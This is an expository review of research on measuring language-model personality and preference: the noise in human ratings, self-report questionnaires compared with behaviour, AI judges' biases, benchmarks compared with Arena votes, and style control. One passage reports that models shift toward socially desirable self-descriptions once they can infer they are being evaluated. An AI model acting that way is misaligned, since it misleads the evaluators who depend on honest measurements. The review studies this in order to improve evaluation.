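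A very noisy set of human ratings can make a good measure look useless. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. When the researchers split the workers into halves, the two sets of averages typically correlated at only 0.049. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full set, which puts the ceiling on even a perfect judge's expected correlation at about 0.30 (√0.093). Grouping the same ratings into broad families of jobs raised the reliability to 0.731 and the ceiling to about 0.85. The paper warns that these ceilings depend on assumptions about the errors. A correlation can also exceed its ceiling by chance, particularly in a small sample.

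The same calculation can rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* tested whether adding irrelevant text to a question disturbs different models on the same questions. The correlations between models were close to zero. On one benchmark, the measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22, so the models did differ in which questions the extra text affected.

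### How one impression colours another

A warmth scale can be highly reliable and still measure things other than warmth. One favourable impression tends to improve others, which psychologists call the "halo effect".

Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025), in *Robots with Attitudes*, found what looks like a halo effect in a preliminary online study. They instructed Vicuna, an open-source language model, to be either agreeable or disagreeable, and recorded one conversation with each version. In both, the chatbot asked questions to guess the word a person had in mind. The agreeable version was polite and kept to the task, while the disagreeable one made snarky comments and showed little interest. Each of the 66 participants read one of the two conversations.

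Readers noticed the intended difference, rating the agreeable chatbot 5.00 for agreeableness on average and the disagreeable one 2.38 on a seven-point scale. They also considered the agreeable chatbot more intelligent. On a slider where 0 was neutral, it averaged 0.47 and the disagreeable one 0.25, a gap of about half the typical spread in readers' ratings. The agreeable chatbot also scored higher for conscientiousness (5.50 against 4.33) and emotional stability (5.39 against 3.33).

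The evidence for a halo effect on perceived intelligence is modest. If the two versions seemed equally intelligent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, and the researchers asked six questions of this kind, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. The study also used only two conversations. The readers may also have had good reason for their judgment because, as Becker and colleagues point out, a chatbot that hinders a guessing game can seem not to understand it.

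A better test changes one quality and holds the other constant. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a model's warmth and competence separately. Raising the model's warmth from minimal to maximal increased perceived warmth by 2.83 points. Raising its competence from minimal to maximal also increased perceived warmth, by 0.86 points, less than a third as much.

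Cox and colleagues varied what people saw before a chatbot's answer. Each of 234 participants described two personal problems to the chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. Two of the three groups saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the answer appeared. The panel text was a short statement of values that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for the purpose, promising either empathy or reliable expertise. It wasn't a record of how the model reached its answer. GPT-4o wrote the answers for all three groups from the same instructions.

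| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Empathetic "thinking" | Expert "thinking" | No visible "thinking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

The empathetic text made the chatbot seem warmer than no visible thinking did, but not significantly more competent, which is evidence against a general halo. The expert text didn't significantly raise competence ratings either, though many participants called that chatbot competent in their written comments. It did raise scores on a separate scale for understanding and trust, from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Some of these effects may come from the five-second wait, which the group with no visible thinking didn't have. Several participants took the wait as a sign of effort. Others said the text had led them to expect a better answer than they got.

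Raising a chatbot's trait levels doesn't always improve the impression it makes in practical tasks. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) gave 150 American adults up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with a chatbot. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to show all of the Big Five traits at a low, medium or high level, with emotional stability replacing its opposite, neuroticism. Fifty people used each version. They rated the medium version the most intelligent, at an average of 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for the low version and 3.82 for the high. They also rated it the most likeable. But similar numbers of people finished all seven planning steps in time with each version (44 with the low, 41 with the medium and 45 with the high).

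The medium version therefore seemed more intelligent without helping more people to finish. It may still have produced better plans, because the study counted completed steps and didn't grade the itineraries. The study also changed all five traits together, so it's hard to tell which of them affected how intelligent the model seemed. The low version was told to be low in conscientiousness and emotional stability as well as friendliness, and any of these could have made it seem less intelligent.

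### Readers and participants

The people in Becker and colleagues' preliminary study only read a conversation. In the main study, 63 other people interacted with a humanoid robot that used the same two personalities. In each of 12 rounds, the participant had 30 seconds to draw an object while the robot commented and tried to guess it. The participant and the robot could chat between rounds.

The participants also noticed the difference in agreeableness, with average scores of 4.70 and 2.70. They liked the agreeable robot more and rated it as safer and more emotionally stable. But the differences in intelligence and conscientiousness that readers had reported were no longer significant. The participants may have had less reason to think the rude robot stupid because they had seen it play the game about as well as the agreeable one. The same image-recognition program supplied the guesses for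 both versions, and the average scores were 6.60 and 6.39 correct guesses out of 12.

The comparison can't settle this because the second study also added a body and facial expressions, changed the game and used a different intelligence scale. With about 30 people in each group, that study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A cleaner experiment would give the participants' transcripts to a second group and have both groups fill in the same scales.

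How a session goes can also affect what a participant thinks of the robot. Participants who found the robot more agreeable tended to score higher in the drawing game. Becker and colleagues suggest that an agreeable robot may encourage people to do better. However, the robot's assigned personality made no significant difference to scores, so doing well may instead have made players think better of the robot.

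Readers are more useful for measuring reliability because many of them can judge the same conversation. When participants each have their own conversation, each conversation gets only one rating, so two participants might disagree because their tastes differ or because the chatbot behaved differently with them. But participants have brought a real problem or goal to the chatbot, as most users do. Cox and colleagues' participants rated the chatbots as warmer when the conversation was about feelings (4.43) than when it was about habits (4.20), so the mix of topics affects the score even when the same people rate both.

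### The rater's own opinions and background

Eder and colleagues asked 1,000 people in Britain for their opinion on one of five subjects, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. Each person then discussed the subject for three to five minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against, and to behave as an extrovert or an introvert.

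On average, participants rated the models that argued for and against space exploration as about equally warm (3.20 and 3.27 out of 5). But individual participants rated a model as warmer, more competent and more trustworthy when its position matched their own. The correlation between agreement and perceived warmth was 0.26. The averages were nearly equal because the sample had similar numbers of people on each side. If most participants had favoured space exploration, they would probably have rated the model that argued for it as warmer, even with no change in what either model wrote.

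Matching the model's personality to the user's had no such benefit. Introverts rated the introverted model lower on warmth, competence and trust than extroverts did, while both groups gave the extroverted model similar ratings. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it harder to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner.

Rahman and Desai found that people gave higher ratings to a chatbot whose personality was closer to their own, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.30. But the medium version, which people liked most, was also generally the closest match. Once the researchers took the version into account, the match explained little more of the variation in ratings.

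Ratings can also depend on the raters' age and gender. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans rated simulated chatbots, some of which behaved like companions. Women and the older half of the sample found the companion-like chatbots less likeable and less humanlike than the others. Men's ratings showed no significant effect, but they may have had a similar reaction that was too small to detect, so this doesn't prove that men and women differ. Researchers should still report who their raters were and check whether the result holds within each group.

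People's impressions of their own reactions can also be wrong. Participants in Eder and colleagues' study found a model more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions before and after the conversation showed that they moved further towards the model's position when it argued against them. Those who already agreed had less room to move, although only 3 percent had started at the end of the scale.

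## Comparing self-descriptions, AI judges and human raters

Asking a model about its own traits is cheaper than using AI judges, and both are cheaper than using human raters. However, the three methods often rank models in different orders, so researchers cannot choose between them on price alone.

### Why researchers gave questionnaires to models

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that a person's scores on a personality questionnaire help to predict how that person will behave in many situations, and that researchers hoped for the same from models. The tests were also ready to use, since psychologists had already checked them on people and self-assessment is simple to run (*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, 2024). Early results looked encouraging because a model usually gave much the same profile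 each time, and different models gave recognisably different ones.

*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that one model could get very different scores from prompts with the same meaning. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) looked at which answers tend to rise and fall together, and found that the patterns in models were largely arbitrary and bore little resemblance to those in people. If a model's answers to the extraversion questions don't rise and fall together, their total doesn't measure extraversion.

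Even the order of the questions affects the answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models the same questionnaires in 250 different orders, with earlier questions and answers kept in the conversation. They turned off random sampling, so only the order changed. Answers to the same question still had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answered 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

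Larger models answered more consistently than small ones, but other expected remedies did little to reduce the variation. Rewriting human-specific questions to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects," left the answers just as variable. Letting models reason in writing before they answered usually increased the variation.

Averaging over many runs removes much of this kind of error. Contreras asked each model every question 30 times, always in a new conversation. Across models, scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher. Averaging can't remove a consistent bias, though, and models tend to give answers that make them look good. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research in which several families of models moved towards socially desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating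 them. Contreras cites a shift of up to 1.2 standard deviations as the questions accumulated, with a stronger effect in more capable models.

To find the cause, Song and colleagues showed seven models a questionnaire item and a definition, and asked whether the item measured the trait or value defined. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on four standard questionnaires, but only 0.09 when the researchers replaced the items with realistic replies to users. The link to agreeableness is obvious in an item about having "a forgiving nature", but not in advice about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly film night.

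The researchers then reworded the items to disguise the traits they measured. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say." The intended trait explained 49 percent of the variation in answers to the original Big Five questionnaire, but 24 percent after the rewording. A similar change to a values questionnaire had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. So at least some of the consistency that impressed early researchers came from models recognising what a question was about.

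### Self-reports compared with behaviour

A biased questionnaire could still be useful if the models that scored higher on a trait also showed more of it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this on 12 models with post-training. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- a card game that rewards some risk-taking but punishes too much
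- a word-association test for stereotyping
- factual questions, some about invented things, to check whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review
- moral dilemmas, to see whether the model changed its answer to agree with a user

For most pairs of trait and task, the expected direction came from research on people, which shows, for example, that those with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. About 24 percent of the links between the models' self-reported traits and their behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the expected direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Chance would normally make only about 5 percent of links significant, so the scores may have had some connection with behaviour, but the human pattern did not predict its direction. Only Alibaba's Qwen3 235B clearly beat chance, with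 82 percent of its significant links in the expected direction.

Similarly, telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but changed its tendency to give in to a user's opinion only slightly and inconsistently.

Each model's result comes from comparing 27 of its runs, with different system prompts and amounts of randomness. It shows whether the model behaved more agreeably in the settings where it described itself as more agreeable. Differences between runs of one model may be mostly noise, so this is a harder test for self-report than comparing an agreeable model with a disagreeable one. The human pattern may also be the wrong standard, because agreeable models may not conform in the way agreeable people do. In that case, a questionnaire could measure agreeableness correctly and still fail this test.

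Song and colleagues came closer to everyday use by testing models on 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply resembled their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. Together, these showed which traits and values went with which replies. The researchers calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, then used these probabilities to rank each model's traits and values.

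Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, and two values questionnaires correlated at 0.74. But the correlations between questionnaire scores and everyday replies averaged only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the replies had some relation to the traits.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the longer Big Five questionnaire, the correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3 235B and −0.50 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Because only five traits are ranked, a couple of swaps in the order can change the correlation a lot. The method also uses five fixed replies, and a model writing freely might express a trait in ways that none of them does.

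### Scenarios tested on people first

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed the tasks in *ActTraitBench* to measure the same traits as the questionnaire. They wrote short scenarios, tested them on Chinese volunteers, and kept the 11 in which people's choices correlated with their questionnaire scores. The respondent answers with a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give away, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, converts the number and explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5.

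Let *K* be a model's questionnaire score for a trait and *D* the score from its decisions. The gap is the average, over the Big Five traits and three runs, of

(K − D)²

The human gap was 0.445, and 11 of the 14 models exceeded it. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 had one of the largest gaps, at 1.789. It rated itself 1.08 out of 5 for neuroticism, close to the lowest possible score, but its decisions scored 3.39. That difference accounts for about three-fifths of its total gap. Thirteen of the 14 models reported less neuroticism than their decisions showed, whereas people's two scores were almost equal.

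Nine models scored lower on openness in the questionnaire than in their decisions, although openness is generally considered desirable, so a bias toward desirable answers can't explain every gap. A small gap also doesn't always mean self-knowledge. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had a gap of 0.189 because most of its scores on both measures were close to the middle of the scale.

Yang and colleagues chose the scenarios because they correlated with questionnaire scores in their own sample, so people's scenario responses and questionnaire scores may agree less in a new sample. The correlations were also moderate, from 0.21 to 0.54 for individual scenarios. A scenario that reveals anxiety in a person doesn't necessarily reveal it in a language model.

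In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents, rather than using special scenarios. As agents, the models carried out tasks in several steps, often using tools. An AI model labelled what the agent did at each step, and a program counted types of words. After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, the researchers kept 79 features that were stable for a given model and differed between models. They grouped these features into six traits.

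The self-reports predicted almost none of this. Models that described themselves as conscientious were barely more likely to state plans as they worked (a correlation of 0.12), and self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.07 with a trait called "energetic." According to Zhao and colleagues, such correlations are around 0.30 in people. The pairing of traits is debatable, however, because an agent counts as energetic if it writes things like "Great, I can see," which is only a small part of what psychologists mean by extraversion.

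### A questionnaire written for language models

All of these studies use questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. Perhaps models can describe themselves accurately, but not in terms of neuroticism or extraversion. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 questions about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers, refusing harmless requests or agreeing with a mistaken user, and gave them to 25 models from 17 developers.

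Of the 300 questions, 240 used a five-point agreement scale. Factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, sorted 100 of these into five traits. Contreras found the same five groups using only the other half of the runs. Answers within each group were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

Each model then answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, which gave 2,500 responses showing how the models behaved. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on the five traits, but no judge rated models from its own company. A total of 151 people rated 300 of the responses using the same statements, with about three people per response. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

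| Trait and what a high score means | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and AI judges | Human raters and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness: adapts to the user, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference: keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness: cautious, refuses unclear requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness: original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
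| Verbosity: adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human raters and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to both. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain the mismatch. Nor can the use of traits borrowed from humans, because these traits were derived from the models' own answers.

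Self-descriptions might predict behaviour better if the questionnaire used a different format. In the 60 questions that Contreras left out of the factor analysis, the model read a description of a situation and chose the response it would be most likely to give. Scores on these questions were unrelated to scores on the agree-or-disagree questions about the same tendencies (the average correlation was −0.07), so a model's self-description depends on how a researcher asks for it.

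### Guardedness and verbosity

Human raters judged the models that described themselves as guarded to be, if anything, slightly less guarded than the others, even though guardedness would seem a good candidate for accurate self-report. Human raters were more consistent about guardedness than about any other trait, and it was the trait on which they agreed best with the AI judges. Developers also deliberately train models to be cautious.

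Some models' descriptions of how guarded they are differed widely from human ratings. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 1.98 standard deviations below average, and people placed it slightly above. Contreras suggests that post-training may teach models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautious they are. That could explain why self-reports are a poor measure of caution, but it doesn't fit Opus 4.6 well, because that model described itself as less guarded than people found it.

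The prompts may be part of the problem. A request for restaurant recommendations gives a model little reason to be cautious. On the four prompts meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation with self-report was 0.35 instead of −0.14. With so few prompts, that result could easily be chance, but it leaves open the possibility that models know something about their own caution that most of the 20 prompts didn't reveal. (An earlier version of the analysis also found a positive correlation for guardedness across all the prompts, but it came from a scoring mistake that Contreras has since corrected.)

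Verbosity was the exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71 percent of the highest value possible given the noise in the ratings. Within single prompts, models that described themselves as verbose also tended to seem verbose to human raters, and this was reliably true only for verbosity.

Self-reported verbosity doesn't seem to reflect how much models write, since it correlated at only 0.12 with the average number of words in a response. It correlated more strongly with how often a model offered further help (0.35), which makes sense because the questions were mostly about unrequested extras. In this sense, a short answer with two disclaimers might be verbose, while a long answer isn't if the question needs it.

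This exception is tentative. With 25 models, the plausible range for the 0.40 correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and a study would need about 50 models to have a good chance of confirming a true correlation of that size. The models also aren't fully independent, because those from the same company often share training data and methods. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity questions no longer grouped in the same way.

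### How well AI judges stand in for people

AI judges' ratings have an average correlation of 0.51 with those of human raters, which makes them far more useful than self-reports, but the correlation varies by trait and by whether a researcher compares whole models or single responses. Contreras also compared AI and human ratings on just the 300 responses that people had read. For whole models, the correlation was 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference. For single responses, it was 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference.

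Human raters often disagreed with each other about single responses, so a low correlation between an AI judge and human ratings at that level doesn't necessarily mean the judge is inaccurate. The reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.18 for responsiveness to 0.43 for guardedness. The three AI judges also disagreed about deference, with an average correlation of 0.32. People and AI models may both lack a consistent standard for what counts as deference in a chatbot.

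AI judges agree more with human raters when the contrasts are clear or the judges have a detailed scoring guide. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that people agreed with a judge on 91 percent of the pairs of texts they compared for traits such as sycophancy or humour. The judge had scored one text in each pair below 20 and the other above 70, so this is weak evidence of agreement on close cases. Yang and colleagues gave their judge the definition of the trait, sample questionnaire items and a description of each score. On 200 responses, its score matched the typical human rater's 64 percent of the time and was within one point 98.5 percent of the time.

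Those responses included both a number and an explanation, which probably made them easier to score than ordinary conversation. A judge can also agree closely with people on average and still distort a comparison. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge's scores with those of three human raters for work people had produced with AI help. Human raters gave an average of 3.52 to work done with GPT models and 3.40 to work done with Claude models. The judge gave 3.85 and 3.56. It scored both higher than the human raters did, but it raised the GPT score more, so the difference between the two grew from 0.12 to 0.29.

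Researchers can adjust for an AI judge that gives higher scores than people do overall. Yang and colleagues convert each of the judge's scores to a percentile, then look up the human score at the same percentile. This corrects for differences in how the judge and people use the scale, but it keeps the responses in the same order. If the judge ranks a long, empty answer above a short, helpful one, the long answer will still rank higher after the adjustment.

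### Length, and what judges share with self-reports

The best-known influences on AI judges include the length of a response, the order in which a judge sees two responses, and a preference for its own writing. In the Contreras study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. These correlations suggest that the judges rated verbosity almost entirely by length, while people also considered whether the extra words were useful.

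The real difference between the judges and the human raters is probably smaller. The judges read 100 responses from each model and the human raters about 12, so the human averages were much noisier. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31, which limits their correlation with word count to about 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.44 by this limit gives an estimated true correlation of 0.79, not far below the judges' figure. This estimate is rough because the reliability is so low, but it means that this comparison alone can't show that length affects judges' ratings much more than people's.

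Responsiveness is a more worrying case. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings, or 0.26 after correcting for noise in the human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have concluded that it measured responsiveness fairly well.

Length and formatting don't explain the pattern. After Contreras adjusted for word count, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67. The study suggests that training may give models a shared idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which they might then use both to describe themselves and to judge others, even where human readers have a different idea.

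The evidence for this is weak. A difference this large between the two correlations would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Contreras didn't correct for the five traits on which such a difference could have appeared, and the result wouldn't have been statistically significant after that correction.

A second check was inconclusive. If self-reports, judges and human raters all reflected a single quality, the correlation between self-reports and human raters should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.3. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

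### Why agreement among judges isn't enough

Researchers often use several judges and report how well they agree. This protects against the quirks of one judge, but not against a bias that they all have. We can divide a judge's score for a response into three parts:

score = T + B + E

Here *T* is how people perceive the response, *B* is a bias common to all the judges, and *E* is one judge's own error. Averaging several judges' scores reduces *E* but not *B*, and when researchers correlate the judges' scores, *B* counts as agreement.

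Suppose the three parts are unrelated to each other, and researchers use three judges. In this invented example, the two panels agree equally well.

| | No shared bias | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation from *T* | 80% | 50% |
| Share of variation from *B* | 0% | 30% |
| Share of variation from *E* | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between any two judges | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of the panel's average with *T* | 0.96 | 0.76 |

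Nothing in the judges' scores distinguishes the two panels. Adding more judges would bring the first panel's correlation with human impressions close to 1, but the second's would never exceed 0.79. Contreras barred judges from rating their own company's models, which removes one source of bias but not a preference that models from every company share. Only human ratings can reveal such a shared preference.

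### The case for AI judges

Some questions require more ratings than researchers could reasonably get from people. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* combined six personality instructions, three roles and three styles of expression, and used 20 ten-turn conversations for each combination in each of two languages, English and Japanese, for a total of 2,160. The AI judge's scores suggested, for example, that a model with no personality instruction seems more conscientious and less open as a salesperson or a customer than in casual chat. A study with a few dozen conversations might have missed such differences.

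The paper bases its case for using an AI judge on research in which AI models' judgements of people's personalities matched human judgements about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who knew them. This research suggests that AI models can pick up the cues that people use, though the paper accepts that judging a person differs from judging a chatbot.

OpenAI's o3-mini also rated the English conversations as a check on the paper's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. According to the paper, this shows consistency between AI judges but doesn't establish that people would give the same ratings.

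Even if an AI judge matched the average person, its score might hide disagreements between users that human ratings would reveal. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites evidence that models can understate how much human responses vary.

A practical compromise is to have people rate a sample of responses and use AI judges for the rest only if the judges agree with people on the sample. Contreras chose the 300 responses for human rating to include every model and prompt, and low, middling and high scores from the judges. The 151 raters received $2.50 each, or less than $400 in total. At the same rate, three human ratings for each of the 2,500 responses would have cost about $3,100, which is affordable for a single study but adds up for a company testing every new version of a model. Researchers have to check agreement on each trait separately, because a judge that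 matches people on guardedness may not match them on deference.

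## Benchmark scores, human votes and the effect of writing style

Benchmark scores predict to some extent which models people prefer, but human votes also depend on how a response looks and sounds, which most benchmarks don't measure. Standard benchmarks usually cost less to run than AI judges and far less than human raters, so developers would need few human votes if benchmark scores predicted them well.

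### Four models from one family

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) studied four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Paid raters compared a Llama response with one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and marked their preference on a seven-point scale. 2,104 people judged 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, with at least three raters for each. The researchers averaged the ratings by topic, which gave each model 55 human scores, and correlated these scores across the four models with results on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

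Most benchmark scores rose and fell with human ratings. The link was among the strongest for MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology, and for ARC, a set of school science questions. OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, showed little relation to human ratings. Human ratings for safety, and for prompts designed to draw out harmful or dishonest answers, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into breaking the rules. Ratings for help with language and for open question answering had no clear relation to most benchmarks.

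Four models are too few to establish much of this. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one in ten will be above 0.8. The study calculated 8,800 correlations (160 × 55), so about 880 would have been above 0.8 even if no benchmark were related to human preference.

The models also differ mainly in size, so any two measures that grow with size will correlate across them. For example, the amount of memory each model needs would probably have predicted the human ratings about as well as many of the benchmarks did.

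Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions were enough to describe all the correlations. Data from four models can never show more than three dimensions, however many there really are, because correlation uses only each model's distance from the average, and any three of those distances determine the fourth.

Finally, the researchers fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict the human scores of the fourth. Most predictions were close, although the researchers warn against reading too much into them. A 34-billion-parameter model is likely to score between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions regardless of the formula. The study is good evidence that larger versions of one model had higher benchmark and human scores. It can't show whether benchmarks predict people's choices between similarly capable models from different companies.

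### Ten models with the same starting point

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that differed only in their post-training. Ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. Visitors at a conference and online then asked their own questions and voted between pairs of anonymous answers. For each of 12 benchmarks, the researchers also calculated how far each model had moved from the base model's score towards that of NVIDIA's own post-trained version. They used the median as the model's overall benchmark score.

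After the first round, the rank correlation between benchmark progress and human votes, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.73. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could be chance. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. After this second round, the correlation was 0.19. Adjusting the votes for length and formatting changes the two correlations to 0.72 and 0.30. With so few models, the drop could be chance, but it is consistent with the changes between rounds. The models that gained most on benchmarks were not the ones that gained most with voters (correlation −0.19).

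How closely benchmark scores correlated with the votes depended heavily on the type of benchmark. In the first round, the correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, in which an AI judge rates answers to real users' requests, but only 0.10 for the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 percent on AIME, three times as much as NVIDIA's version with its reasoning turned off, but voters ranked it eighth of the ten. Muse Spark's model had learned to reason at great length before answering. In 8.6 percent of its answers, the reasoning used up all the available space and the website had to prompt it for a final answer.

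A model's writing style can also distort its benchmark scores. One science test requires each answer to end with a line in the form "Answer: X". The model that StepFun's Step 5 Preview trained left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3 percent. Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25 percent. A person reading the same answers would often have seen which option the model chose.

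Results also vary in other recent comparisons. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between benchmark scores and user satisfaction, but it covered only seven models, all of which work with audio. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings by AI judges with Arena's ranking from human votes. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.48, which means that the judges and the voters ordered about 74 percent of model pairs the same way.

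All of these figures concern the average voter. *SlopBench* (2026) describes research by Garbacea and colleagues, who ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena voters. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 under one scoring method and 0.43 under another. A result that depends so heavily on the method is probably noisy, so it is hard to tell how much people's tastes differ. Even the higher figure suggests that the top model in a public ranking may not be the best choice for a particular user.

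### Adding style to the vote formula

In 2024, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranked OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested whether long, neatly formatted answers were part of the reason. Their method, style control, estimates how much style affects votes and removes that effect from the models' scores.

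A program first counts four features of each response: its length in tokens (words or parts of words), and the number of headings, lists and passages in bold. If *f* is the count for one feature, the difference between responses A and B is

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens. The program then rescales each feature so that 1 means one standard deviation across all the votes.

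Next, it adds the four differences to the Bradley–Terry formula, which otherwise contains only the two models' scores, *u*:

P(A beats B) = σ(u_A − u_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Finally, it finds the values of *u* and γ that together make the actual votes most probable. The *u* values are the models' scores with style held equal. Each γ is a style coefficient that measures how strongly one feature is associated with winning when the other features stay the same.

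Suppose models A and B are equally strong and format their answers similarly, but A's answers usually have 600 tokens and B's have 200. The difference in length divided by the combined length is 400 / 800, or 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the rescaled value is 2. Arena's 2024 coefficient for length was 0.249, so the sum in brackets is 0.498 and A should win about 62 percent of the votes. An ordinary ranking would place A about 87 points ahead on Arena's scale, while a ranking with style control would give them equal scores.

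The program can separate style from strength because each model's style varies from answer to answer. A wordy model sometimes gives a shorter answer than its rival, and the votes in those cases show how it does without its usual advantage in length. If each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the two effects would be very difficult to tell apart.

In 2024, adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT model at the time. According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view of Arena's ranking since May 2025.

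### Tone and emoji

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method in April 2025 after noticing that newer models sounded more emotional. They counted emoji and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each model's side of the conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. The table shows their coefficients next to Arena's earlier ones and those from the two rounds of voting in the Huang study.

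| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Huang and colleagues, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Emoji | | −0.004 | | |
| Very positive tone | | 0.029 | | |
| Positive tone | | 0.015 | | |
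| Neutral tone | | −0.026 | | |
| Negative tone | | −0.043 | | |
| Very negative tone | | −0.003 | | |

On Arena, length was more than five times as strongly linked with winning as any other feature. A cheerful tone helped a little and a neutral one hurt a little. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after the adjustment, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

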